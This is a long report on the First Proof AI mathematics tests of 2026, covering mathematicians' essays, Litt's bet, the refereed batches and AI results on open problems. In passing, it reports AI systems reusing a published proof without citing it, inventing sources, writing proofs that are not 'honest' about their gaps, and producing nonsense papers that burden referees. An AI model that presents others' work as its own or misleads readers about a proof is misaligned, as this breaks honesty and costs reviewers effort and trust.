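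On 10 June, when it introduced the results of the second batch, Scientific American returned to its original description of February's results as "mixed".

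## Essays by Daniel Litt and Tamara Kolda

Two mathematicians wrote essays about what the first-batch results meant for their profession. Litt published *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* on his own website on 20 February, and Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* appeared in Harris's newsletter about a day later. Litt had followed the test from outside. The economics blog Marginal Revolution wrote in *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) that people generally see him as a sceptic who pushes back at hype. Kolda was an organiser and had written question 10.

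Litt and Kolda agreed on much of what the models did badly. Litt still concluded that he had been underrating AI, while Kolda did not think it would replace mathematicians.

### Litt's bet

In March 2025, Litt was arguing on social media about overblown predictions for AI when Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026), Besiroglu put up $250, and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost.

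*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) set out the terms of the bet on a prediction market. Besiroglu would win if the best models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Computing for each paper could cost up to $100,000, and no one could give the models detailed mathematical guidance. Litt, who would judge the bet, commented under the market that a single paper would not normally be enough, because the bet was a proxy for whether the best models are better than top mathematicians at research. He would make an exception if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis.

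Litt risked $750 to win $250, so the bet was attractive to him only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25% chance of being right. In his February essay, he wrote that he now expected to lose, which means he put that chance above 50%.

First Proof was only part of the reason, as Litt wrote that he had been slowly revising his timelines for a year. He had been much more cautious in an undated podcast by the research group Epoch AI, apparently recorded a few months before First Proof. In it, he said the hardest open problems AI had solved were about as hard as a middling or easy Olympiad problem. He doubted that the models raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, and thought they had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required."

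#### The forecast and the count

Litt had expected two or three correct solutions from public models. In the essay he estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the ten problems, and he concluded that he had underrated the models that already existed. (OpenAI was claiming five by then, and Google DeepMind had not yet published its paper, so part of this count presumably rested on provisional verdicts.)

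The conclusion doesn't quite follow from those two numbers, because the forecast covered only public models and the higher count includes proofs from OpenAI's unreleased model. Better evidence came four days later in Google DeepMind's report on Aletheia, one version of which had solved five problems with a model that existed before the test began.

#### How the bet ended

Litt conceded the bet in early August, less than 18 months after it began. OpenAI had just announced that its new model, Astra, had produced significant results on several long-standing problems. The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-generated paper, and Litt told Be Giant that what he had bet against "still has not happened", though he expected it very soon.

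Litt was right in February that he would lose, but he had wrongly imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. By August the models were doing high-quality work, but only in what he called a fairly small sliver of mathematics.

Litt's exception came up in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where certain functions equal zero. The original hypothesis dates from 1859. It is still debatable whether Alpöge's part in the work means it was not fully autonomous, but it would be hard to argue that Litt conceded too easily.

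### The hint on question 6

Critics of OpenAI's submission had good reason to discount its proof for question 6, because one of the prompts named a method for the model to use. Litt thought the hint mattered little for the prospects of automation.

There is a good case for this view. A person who names a known method contributes a choice that software can often make by brute force. Suppose 20 standard methods might work on a problem in graph theory. A harness could ask for a proof by each in turn, so removing the person would require up to 20 times as much computation but not a more capable model. A hint that supplied a new construction would be different, because no one could have listed it beforehand.

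The argument depends on a reliable way to recognise the right proof. If 19 of the 20 attempts fail and the checker wrongly accepts one failure in ten, the harness will return about two wrong proofs along with the correct one, and an expert will have to read all three. Aletheia got no hints and didn't solve question 6, so automating the choice of proof was probably not trivial in February, although Aletheia also used a different model.

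Litt and the critics were asking different questions. The hint matters a lot for judging whether OpenAI's proof was an autonomous solution, but much less for predicting how soon a system could do the same without help.

### What Litt still found missing

Litt's essay did not endorse the February proofs. He counted only one credible solution that anyone had formalised (written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it). For the others, readers had to rely on experts' judgement, and the experts sometimes changed their minds.

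This complaint was fair in February but became less important within the year. Alpöge's proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Zvi (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community had verified it.

Litt also found many of the solutions unreadable, and formalisation does little to fix that. At one line per second, without breaks, a person would need about 200 days to read Alpöge's code. The computer check is an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true needs another account of the proof. In a talk he published in August as *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) also warned that a formal version can differ from the English text it is supposed to represent in ways readers may not notice. Readers could then trust the statement but not the explanation next to it.

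His last complaint was that the models couldn't detect their own errors. This was somewhat too strong as a general description of the February systems. ChatGPT had reported that it could not solve question 6, and Aletheia had returned no answer for four problems, although experts rejected three answers that had passed its checks.

There had been some progress by October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems in the third batch. This saved referees from reading up to five bad proofs, but they counted only three of the five answers it did submit as correct.

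### The Library of Babel

The title of Litt's essay comes from a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that contains every possible book of a certain length. Almost all the books are gibberish, and the librarians spend their lives looking for one that makes sense. Litt imagines a library of proofs generated by superintelligent AI and asks what mathematicians would do if they had it.

His answer is optimistic. A proof explains nothing until someone reads it, so people would still have to explore the library, decide which parts were worth understanding and teach them to others. The thought experiment is useful because it assumes from the start that AI can prove everything. Better models therefore would not weaken Litt's argument, as they could weaken the claim that mathematicians will always be needed to prove theorems.

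Litt developed the argument in September in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). He wrote that proving theorems cannot be the goal of mathematics, because a computer could do it trivially by repeatedly applying the rules of logic to the standard axioms. It would eventually reach every provable theorem, but almost none of them would interest anybody. Even a much smarter machine that found the interesting ones and explained them beautifully would not "in itself, produce human understanding of those answers".

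In his first essay, in February, Litt assumed superintelligent AI for the sake of argument. But in September, his premise was that AI systems better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics would arrive soon.

The thought experiment leaves out who will pay for the reading. Universities mostly reward mathematicians for publishing theorems. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt wrote that some people were already using AI to produce several short papers a day, which hardly anyone read, sometimes not even the author. A library that grows because adding to it helps people's careers may do little for human understanding. Litt said he was not predicting this outcome, but he considered it plausibly the default if academic mathematics didn't adapt.

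### Kolda's case from inside the project

Kolda began with the organisers' score of two out of ten. She mentioned that companies and individuals had shared their own attempts, but gave no count for them. Even so, she wrote that AI would change mathematical research forever, and that she had been increasingly impressed as she used it in her own work.

Kolda described an AI system as a set of equations with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and had "no illusions" that it was conscious or genuinely reasoned. In her experience, a model can probably solve a problem if the solution is in its training data or on the web, even if it has to translate the terminology or combine parts from several sources. She thought the chance of success was proportional to how common the general approach is in the literature.

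That fits her own question, where both models had used a published technique without citing it. It fits less well with Aletheia's solution to question 7, which Google DeepMind reported a few days after Kolda wrote. A common approach may have been enough to solve that problem, but it had been open until recently, so it would not have been an obvious candidate under her rule.

#### Sources and scrapple

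Kolda called the models' inability to give reliable sources "a killer". The problem is partly one of credit, but missing or invented sources also make a proof harder to check, because readers have to reconstruct steps they could otherwise look up.

She also worried about what happens when people pass such work on. As vice president for publications at SIAM, a professional society for applied mathematicians, she deals with cases of author misconduct. She called AI output that people mix into their own papers without careful checking "scrapple", after a Pennsylvanian dish made of pork scraps. Invented citations are easy to catch, but editors and referees take much longer to find weak arguments, missing citations and incoherent reasoning.

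Litt had noticed the same thing in his own field. He told Epoch AI that he had counted 12 or 13 new papers on the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, over two months. All but one were nonsense, and their style suggested that language models had written them. He used to spot a nonsense paper in about ten seconds, but now needed a few minutes, and at worst had to read as far as the middle. Referees therefore need at least ten times as long to reject a bad paper, while bad papers are becoming easier to write.

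This was the best-supported part of both Litt's and Kolda's arguments, and the problem persisted as models improved. In October, Brumfiel (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?*, that AI-written proofs had left mathematicians with a lot of extra work.

The problem with sources may be easier to reduce. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked a model to cite the results it used, and its responses contained 3.3 citations on average. But with this request, the model seemed to put more effort into reviewing the literature and less into the problem. Jenne and colleagues also counted citations but did not check whether each one was the true source of an idea, which is what Kolda had needed for question 10.

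#### Judgement

Kolda thought that if all these faults could be fixed, the mathematician's main role would be to judge what questions to ask, what theorems to prove and what algorithms to write. This judgement takes experience, which she said is why an adviser's main job is to help a beginner choose a problem. In her own work in applied mathematics, she mostly turns a client's vague problem into a precise question.

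Kolda doubted that AI could replace the collaborators who had helped her answer such questions. She wrote that AI has no desire to solve a problem and no opinion on whether the question makes sense. Her collaborators argue with her about whether they are asking the right question and sometimes change how she sees the whole subject.

Kolda was drawing on her career, not on First Proof, which didn't test the ability to choose questions. Her experience is reasonable evidence of what good collaborators do, but weaker evidence of what future models can't do.

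Kolda ended her essay by hoping that people who care about their work and have a stake in its correctness will keep producing mathematics. This is a view about how research should be done, and it could be right even if AI gains every ability she found missing. She later signed the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which sets out principles for using AI responsibly in research.

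### Blumberg's interview

Blumberg talked to Columbia News on the day Litt's essay came out. Kolda thanked him, among others, for comments on her essay, so their agreement does not come from two independent observers.

He agreed with her that the models had solved the problems closest to the existing literature, and that the best mathematics introduces new ideas. But he said that claiming machines could never have such ideas would be "an irresponsible position to take", and that what AI can do would probably change quickly.

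Blumberg also objected to the popular argument that AI will rapidly become good at mathematics because it has become good at programming. He didn't think programming was a very instructive example, because programmers are usually happy to reuse someone else's solution, while research mathematicians look for problems that nobody has solved.

Litt had taken nearly the opposite position on the podcast. He thought the main obstacle to AI doing high-quality research was that it couldn't carry out long tasks, in mathematics or anywhere else. Once models could do software projects that take a person six months, he wouldn't be surprised if they could do good mathematics too. He admitted that this was in tension with his other complaint, that the models didn't have good ideas. But he thought a new technique might sometimes be a hundred known things put together, and that finding it required time,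 among other things.

Blumberg used AI in his own work mainly to prepare bibliographies. This need not conflict with Kolda's complaint about invented sources, because a mathematician can quickly check a list of papers in a familiar field, whereas Kolda had to work out where an unattributed idea had come from. Blumberg also saw an opportunity in the range of mathematics that the models cover. Sawhney, his colleague at Columbia, had told him how a model helped solve a problem by finding a similar one in another part of mathematics, where a specialist might never have looked.

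Litt was least certain about the wider effects. He said people are very bad at guessing what happens when something expensive becomes nearly free. For example, the writers of *Star Trek* foresaw pocket communicators but not Instagram.

### Whether the missing abilities would stay missing

All three thought the models were already useful for some tasks, and Litt and Kolda both worried about the effort of checking their output. They disagreed most about how much to infer from the models' current weaknesses. Kolda treated the lack of judgement as a lasting difference between people and machines. Blumberg thought the limits he saw might not last, and Litt was willing to bet that the models would keep improving, or at least to admit that he had bet against this too confidently.

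In September Litt wrote that AI arguably still did worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining mathematics. He thought it would be unwise for universities to respond by rewarding those skills more, because universities change slowly and the models improve quickly, so the gap might be gone by the time a university had reorganised.

This argument is about which mistake would do more harm, and it doesn't prove that the gap will close. Litt noted that mathematicians could adjust later if the models remained weak in some area. The argument seems sound as advice to an institution. Kolda's confidence would be a risky basis for the same decision, even if she turns out to be right.

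### From lemmas to research

Litt's change of mind depends partly on the premise that a system able to prove research lemmas is on its way to doing research. He and Kolda would probably both qualify that premise.

An obvious mathematical objection is that a system could prove six out of ten separate lemmas and still have almost no ability to write a long paper. Suppose a paper needs 20 lemmas, each depending on the last, and the system gets one try at each. If it proves each lemma with a probability of 60%, its chance of completing the paper is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. At 95% per lemma the chance is about 36%, so a fairly small improvement in reliability could make a large difference.

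Real research is more forgiving, because a mathematician who sees that one route has failed can try another. A system can do the same if it detects the failure. Litt's complaint that models don't detect their own errors therefore matters more than it first appears. Without good checks, a system will build the rest of the paper on a mistake instead of retrying the faulty lemma until it succeeds.

The other objection is that the lemmas may be the easy part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he considers his second-best result. It is "shockingly easy to prove", in a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra, once the preliminaries are right. Most of the achievement was finding the right setting. A model given that setting could have proved the theorem without doing the work Bessis was proud of. Every First Proof question gave the models a similar advantage.

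Jenne and colleagues ran the most direct test of AI on problems beyond lemmas. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers, one per paper, after using AI to filter out those that seemed already settled. One model tried to prove or refute each conjecture, and stronger models then tried the ones left unresolved. The researchers gave the models no mathematical hints specific to any problem.

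| Attempt | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 |

The models proposed an answer to 125 of the 200. About 84% of these passed a check by another run of the same model, which leaves roughly 105, or just over half the sample. No outside experts refereed the answers, so the number of correct answers could be lower. The median attempt cost less than $2.

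This is much better than one would expect if the models could only prove lemmas somebody had already proved. But the answers were often less impressive than the total. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed the check, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Some exploited a condition missing from the conjecture, for example by using a graph with a single vertex. The responses also introduced very few new definitions, where one might look for the kind of preparatory work Bessis describes.

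On balance, AI's success on lemmas in February was a better sign of how well it would answer questions people had already asked than Kolda's essay suggests. Within ten months, AI had settled problems far harder than any in the first batch. The February results were a much poorer guide to whether AI would build theories, and in August Litt still thought the models lacked many of the skills people use to do good mathematics.

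### Desire and viewpoint

Kolda was probably right that the models have no desire to solve a problem, but it isn't clear why that would limit what they can prove. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on its author's motives. Desire matters to human mathematicians partly because it keeps them working after their first ten ideas have failed, and a harness can get the same persistence by starting another attempt. Litt told Be Giant that the models were so far ahead of people in some respects, such as knowledge, that this could make up for the human skills they lacked.

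A lack of opinions might be a more serious handicap, since a good collaborator will say when a question is badly posed, but the experiment by Jenne and colleagues suggests that models can do some of this. When a model refuted a conjecture with a trivial example, it frequently also listed changes to the statement that would rule the example out, which is close to telling the author what they should have asked.

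A model's ability to choose questions is harder to assess. Litt wrote in August that one could ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick some conjectures, resolve them and check the work. So a model can pick from conjectures that people have published, though it may not choose well.

Litt thought that the models, and the people using them, seemed to be solving the same problems. Three groups produced very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige in probability theory almost simultaneously, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the result. Alpöge posted an Anthropic model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and an internal OpenAI model then replicated it. Anthropic also replicated many of OpenAI's results.

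Some of this was deliberate, since companies like to show that they can match a rival. But Litt had also said on the podcast that there were only three or four good models, and that they varied much less than mathematicians do. Different people can prove different theorems partly because they think about the subject in different ways. If most researchers rely on the same few models, they may explore fewer directions even while proving more theorems. Kolda's point about viewpoint may therefore be right about mathematics as a whole, even though viewpoint does not limit any single proof in the way she suggested.

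## What later rounds asked and showed

The organisers announced a second batch on 14 March and set three conditions, each in response to something that had gone wrong in February. They would run the AI systems themselves, no person could help a system once it had the problems, and paid, anonymous referees would judge the answers.

### What the organisers wanted to fix

In February the companies ran their own systems and reported the results themselves. OpenAI's model changed during the week, and its researchers kept no clear transcripts. Abouzaid told Scientific American in March that the organisers had to run any non-public model themselves, because otherwise it wasn't clear what they were testing.

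Williams had asked how to judge how much of a proof is human and how much is AI. The organisers never found a way to do this, so they banned human help. The score therefore reflects only the AI's work, but few mathematicians would choose to work that way. Neither of the later batches measured what an expert and a model can do together.

The referees' job was to settle which proofs were right. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reported that the organisers had found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet. Anthropic and OpenAI donated some of the money needed to assemble the 30 specialists. The donations came without conditions, and the organisers didn't pay themselves from them. But Harris had attributed the unusual tone of the February coverage to the fact that the industry hadn't paid for the event, and now it had paid for part of it.

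Abouzaid also wanted to tell young people what the field would look like in a few years, and he said this required knowing what the systems can do. Hairer had tried to reassure a student in February with little evidence beyond his own experience. A series of controlled tests can show how fast the models are changing, though it can't forecast a career.

#### Why Aletheia was absent

The final rules were stricter than Abouzaid's remark in March implied. Every system had to be a public model, or a harness that called only public models and whose code the organisers could publish. According to Moskowitz, the organisers turned down offers to test internal models. Williams explained that a test meant as a public service should cover systems the public can use. Castelvecchi (2026) noted in the Nature article *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the rules excluded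 Google DeepMind's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The choice made the results more useful to ordinary mathematicians, but without any internal systems in the test, nobody could find out why the companies had done so much better than the public. In March, Scientific American had presented the second round as a way to answer that question. Barreto, who had been disappointed by the February results, told Castelvecchi that he would have enjoyed seeing the companies' internal models tested, to find out where the frontier was.

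### The second batch

Outside mathematicians supplied the problems this time, with proofs of up to eight pages. They also recorded in advance what was new in each proof and how hard they thought the problem was. Gilbert, one of the contributors, wrote in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate problems. In late April the contributors tried their problems on several public models, under an arrangement that stopped the companies from keeping the questions. With a 30-minute limit, none of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose. Public models had solved two of February's ten, so the new set was probably harder.

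Abouzaid and colleagues ran four systems between 28 May and 1 June. Each got the ten problems in a file and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further interaction. On 4 and 5 June, 30 specialists met at Harvard to grade 39 proofs. The proofs were labelled with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. At least two referees read each proof.

A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A referee who wasn't sure whether a gap was minor had to ask whether a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. The organisers also told the referees that a correct, comprehensible proof should pass however bad its citations were.

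| System | Main model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | First, with 6 or 7 solved | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Second | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, no harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Third, with 4 or 5 solved | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fourth | about $1,014 |

(Momus suffered from what looked like timeouts during the run, so its last place is poor evidence about Gemini.)

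Sources differ on whether ProofCouncil solved six or seven problems in the second batch, partly because seven is also the number of problems that at least one system solved. Castelvecchi gave six, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave six or seven and explained that some proofs fell between minor and major revisions. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the second batch, which makes its June score seven. All of these counts are based on the same verdicts. Because of a technical fault, ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6, so its June score covers nine problems rather than ten.

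The harness helped solve a few extra problems, but it was expensive to run. Abouzaid complained to Howlett that some runs had cost almost $1,000 and ended in a wrong answer. ProofCouncil, for example, spent $951 on problem 4, on which no system made substantial progress. Abouzaid worried that grant proposals would soon include large budgets for buying computation from technology companies.

### What the referees saw

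How long people had taken to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 5, about a randomly driven equation, had taken its authors four or five weeks, and one system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees. Larry Guth had proved the statement in problem 4 in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but every system failed to solve it.

Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Blumberg had drawn the same conclusion in February from two correct answers. The evidence was better in June because the referees checked every proof for missing sources, not just the good ones.

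#### Problem 2: a borrowed proof

A Möbius band is a strip of paper with its ends joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that the strip must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide, which settled a conjecture open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he asked about surfaces made of triangles that change their lengths in particular ways. His published theorem doesn't apply directly to these surfaces. A system would have to find its own proof, or identify his paper as relevant and adapt the argument.

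Three systems translated it. Two never cited Schwartz's paper, although they reused his labels for the parts of the figure, and the third cited it only as background for the other half of the problem. All three proofs passed because the mathematics was right, but Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. No system produced one for the half he had solved in his paper. For the other half, ProofCouncil built an example from six triangles that surprised the referees.

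#### Problem 3: two partial answers

Some non-negative weights add up to 1. Each is included with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the included weights add up to $p$ on average. For which $p$ is their sum at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, whatever the weights?

$$P(T \ge p) \ge p$$

$T$ is the total of the weights that count. With three equal weights and $p = 0.4$, $T$ reaches 0.4 only if at least two count. The probability of that is $3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$, so the inequality fails.

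Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had connected the inequality to a conjecture in combinatorics, which let them prove it for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil did not make this connection. It showed that the inequality fails for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and that it holds if $p$ is 1 divided by a whole number, or 2 divided by a whole number that is at least 6. The last of these results appears to be new.

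The mathematicians' and ProofCouncil's answers are both incomplete and overlap very little. The mathematicians had the better idea, but ProofCouncil settled more of the values one might try first. The referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new, so "solved" in the June score can include results the contributors did not know.

### The June headlines

Howlett's headline on 10 June gave AI a "C–". Castelvecchi's headline two days later was that humans had outperformed it. On 17 June, Husain (2026) went further in a Gulf News article titled *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. Moskowitz's article for Harvard included the line "Humans still doing the heavy lifting".

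These headlines are much like February's, and those saying humans won have the same flaw as the Harvard Gazette's. The human score was again ten out of ten by design, and no mathematician sat the test. Castelvecchi has a partial defence because he compared the systems with "top human expertise", which could mean the combined knowledge of all the contributors, and AI did fall short of that in June. But the headline is about AI in general, and the strongest systems weren't allowed to enter.

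The C– in Howlett's headline was, if anything, generous for the score, since on a common American scale 70% is a C– and 60% is a D–. It was less fair to the achievement, because a C– suggests that a good student could have got an A. In March Howlett had called a round in which the best system solved six problems "surprising". By June a system built on public models got a similar score without human help, from referees who didn't know which system's work they were reading. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also solved at least twice as many problems as the public models had in February. Howlett's opening verdict, that the models were becoming useful but deeply flawed assistants, was more accurate than the grade.

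Johnson (2026) took a different view in a Washington Post article, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. The rest of the headline asked whether AI meant it was over. Johnson began with the June results, which made humans look comfortably ahead of public systems on lemmas that people had already proved. But much of the article was about OpenAI's success in May, when an internal model settled a question that had been open since 1946.

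### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, on problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's harness Siege and three other harnesses. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and a wrong answer could now lose points. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

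| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Public models without a harness | 2 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Best result with a harness on public models | 2 or 3, all outside groups together | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| All systems together | 8, including internal ones | 7 | 10 |

Small differences in score mean little when a batch has only ten problems. If OpenAI's public model had not improved between June and October and the problems were equally hard, its score would still rise from five to seven or more about a third of the time. The gain from two in February to seven in October is harder to attribute to chance, because it would happen less than 4% of the time on the same assumptions, and the later problems had longer proofs.

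A harness does not always help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* counts four problems solved by MerLean, an academic harness that could call GPT-6 Astra, and seven solved by Astra alone. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but each extra problem cost over $900, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's correct proofs.

The fifth system, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000 and solved nothing. The referees thought it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, one of the two models the organisers had tried in February. Outsiders could now match the companies' February results, but only by paying those companies or their competitors.

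Citations had improved since June, but the referees considered them adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. The organisers' February definition of success included the standards of scholarship in the literature, so Astra could have scored at most four under it. The writing was weaker still, with a third of ProofCouncil's answers getting a negative average score for exposition.

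The Russian technology site SecurityLab covered the results the next day in Antipov (2026), *Поздравляем, ИИ почти догнал математиков. Готовьте кошельки, бесплатный ум закончился*. The headline congratulated readers because AI had "almost caught up with mathematicians" and told them to get their wallets ready. The remark about wallets was well founded. But saying that AI had "almost caught up" meant using the contributors' guaranteed ten as the human score. The Gazette had done the same, but drew the opposite conclusion.

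The test is becoming less able to measure improvement, because a system that already solves nine problems out of ten can improve very little on the next batch unless the problems get harder. First Proof plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027 and will separately test open-weight systems to find out how they fail.

### Open problems from May to November

First Proof only uses problems that people have solved, so it can't show whether AI can go further than they have. Other results did.

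In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. In September OpenAI released a 166-page proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026). On 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered 63% of these problems fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

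Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof. Kai Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November.

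Success rates on open problems were much lower than on First Proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported in May that an AI agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. OpenAI's October results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. An AI system can therefore prove most of the lemmas in a First Proof batch and still fail on the great majority of open problems. But a low success rate matters less if trying thousands of problems is cheap. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation.

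### Whether mathematics was safe

Hairer told a worried student in February that mathematics was quite safe, but in June he told Johnson that "of course, everybody's impressed". He also complained that it takes a lot of effort to be sure an AI proof is right, partly because the models don't write "in an honest way". He had made the complaint about honesty in February too.

Liu described a refereeing system called OSVerify that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's reviewers had missed all of these mistakes, although the main conclusions still held. In another case, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. People still have to check proofs, and in June the organisers needed 30 specialists to check 39 of them.

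That gives some support to the view that mathematicians will remain useful, but it doesn't make a career in mathematics safe. According to Gilbert, the mathematicians who met in April to write problems for the second batch spent a long time discussing what their work meant for graduate students and young faculty. The one junior faculty member in the group was the most vocal about being "freaked out", and the others assured him that he would get tenure. One person's worry is weak evidence of how young mathematicians feel in general, though he is the kind of young mathematician Abouzaid wanted to advise.

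Whether young mathematicians are right to worry depends partly on what universities reward. Williams told Johnson it was a misconception that mathematicians just pull a conjecture from a box and try to prove it. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists the other steps, such as explaining a proof, getting colleagues to absorb it and working it into the textbooks. Tao warned in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Three months later, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Explaining a proof like that would take a lot of work, but few mathematicians have built a career on explaining other people's theorems.

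Hairer's reassurance was therefore too strong. Proving well-posed statements was the part of mathematics least protected from AI, and it is the skill that gets most young mathematicians their first jobs.

### Whether models can have new ideas

Hairer had said in February that he hadn't seen a plausible example of a model coming up with a genuinely new idea or concept. If a new idea means an approach that the experts on a problem hadn't thought of, the second batch produced examples, including the solution to problem 5.

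A stricter reader can still call such proofs new combinations of old methods, though most human theorems would fail the same test. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians could rule them out only in a narrowing sliver. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

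The Riemann proof is less clear-cut because a mathematician took part. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In February, Williams didn't know how to judge this kind of mixed work.

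Some statistical evidence also suggests that the models don't simply retrace human proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compares the results that different proofs cite. Two AI proofs of the same statement were nearly twice as similar to each other as an AI proof was to a human one, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on more complex statements.

First Proof still doesn't test whether AI can come up with new concepts and questions. Srivastava told Moskowitz that AI had so far shown aptitude only for the last stage of research, proving answers. A colleague of his had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one was really good. The junior mathematician in Gilbert's account gave the models several recent papers and asked for follow-up questions. One of the questions would have been enough for a paper, which left him "stunned, excited, and demoralized".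 These are anecdotes, and one good question in a hundred would be a poor rate for a human colleague. But a mathematician can read a hundred questions in an afternoon, so the rate would not have to rise much to be useful.

### Whether Litt had underrated the models

The later batches tested newer models, so their scores can't show whether Litt had underrated the ones that existed in February. The scores are more relevant to his forecast that he would lose his bet about the models of 2030.

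He turned out to be too cautious about the pace of progress, even after changing his mind. He conceded the bet with more than three years left, and in October a single public model solved seven problems. His later premise that AI would soon surpass people at most or all of mathematics doesn't necessarily contradict his remark in March that he didn't expect to be useless in five years, since he had described his job to Scientific American as trying to understand things.
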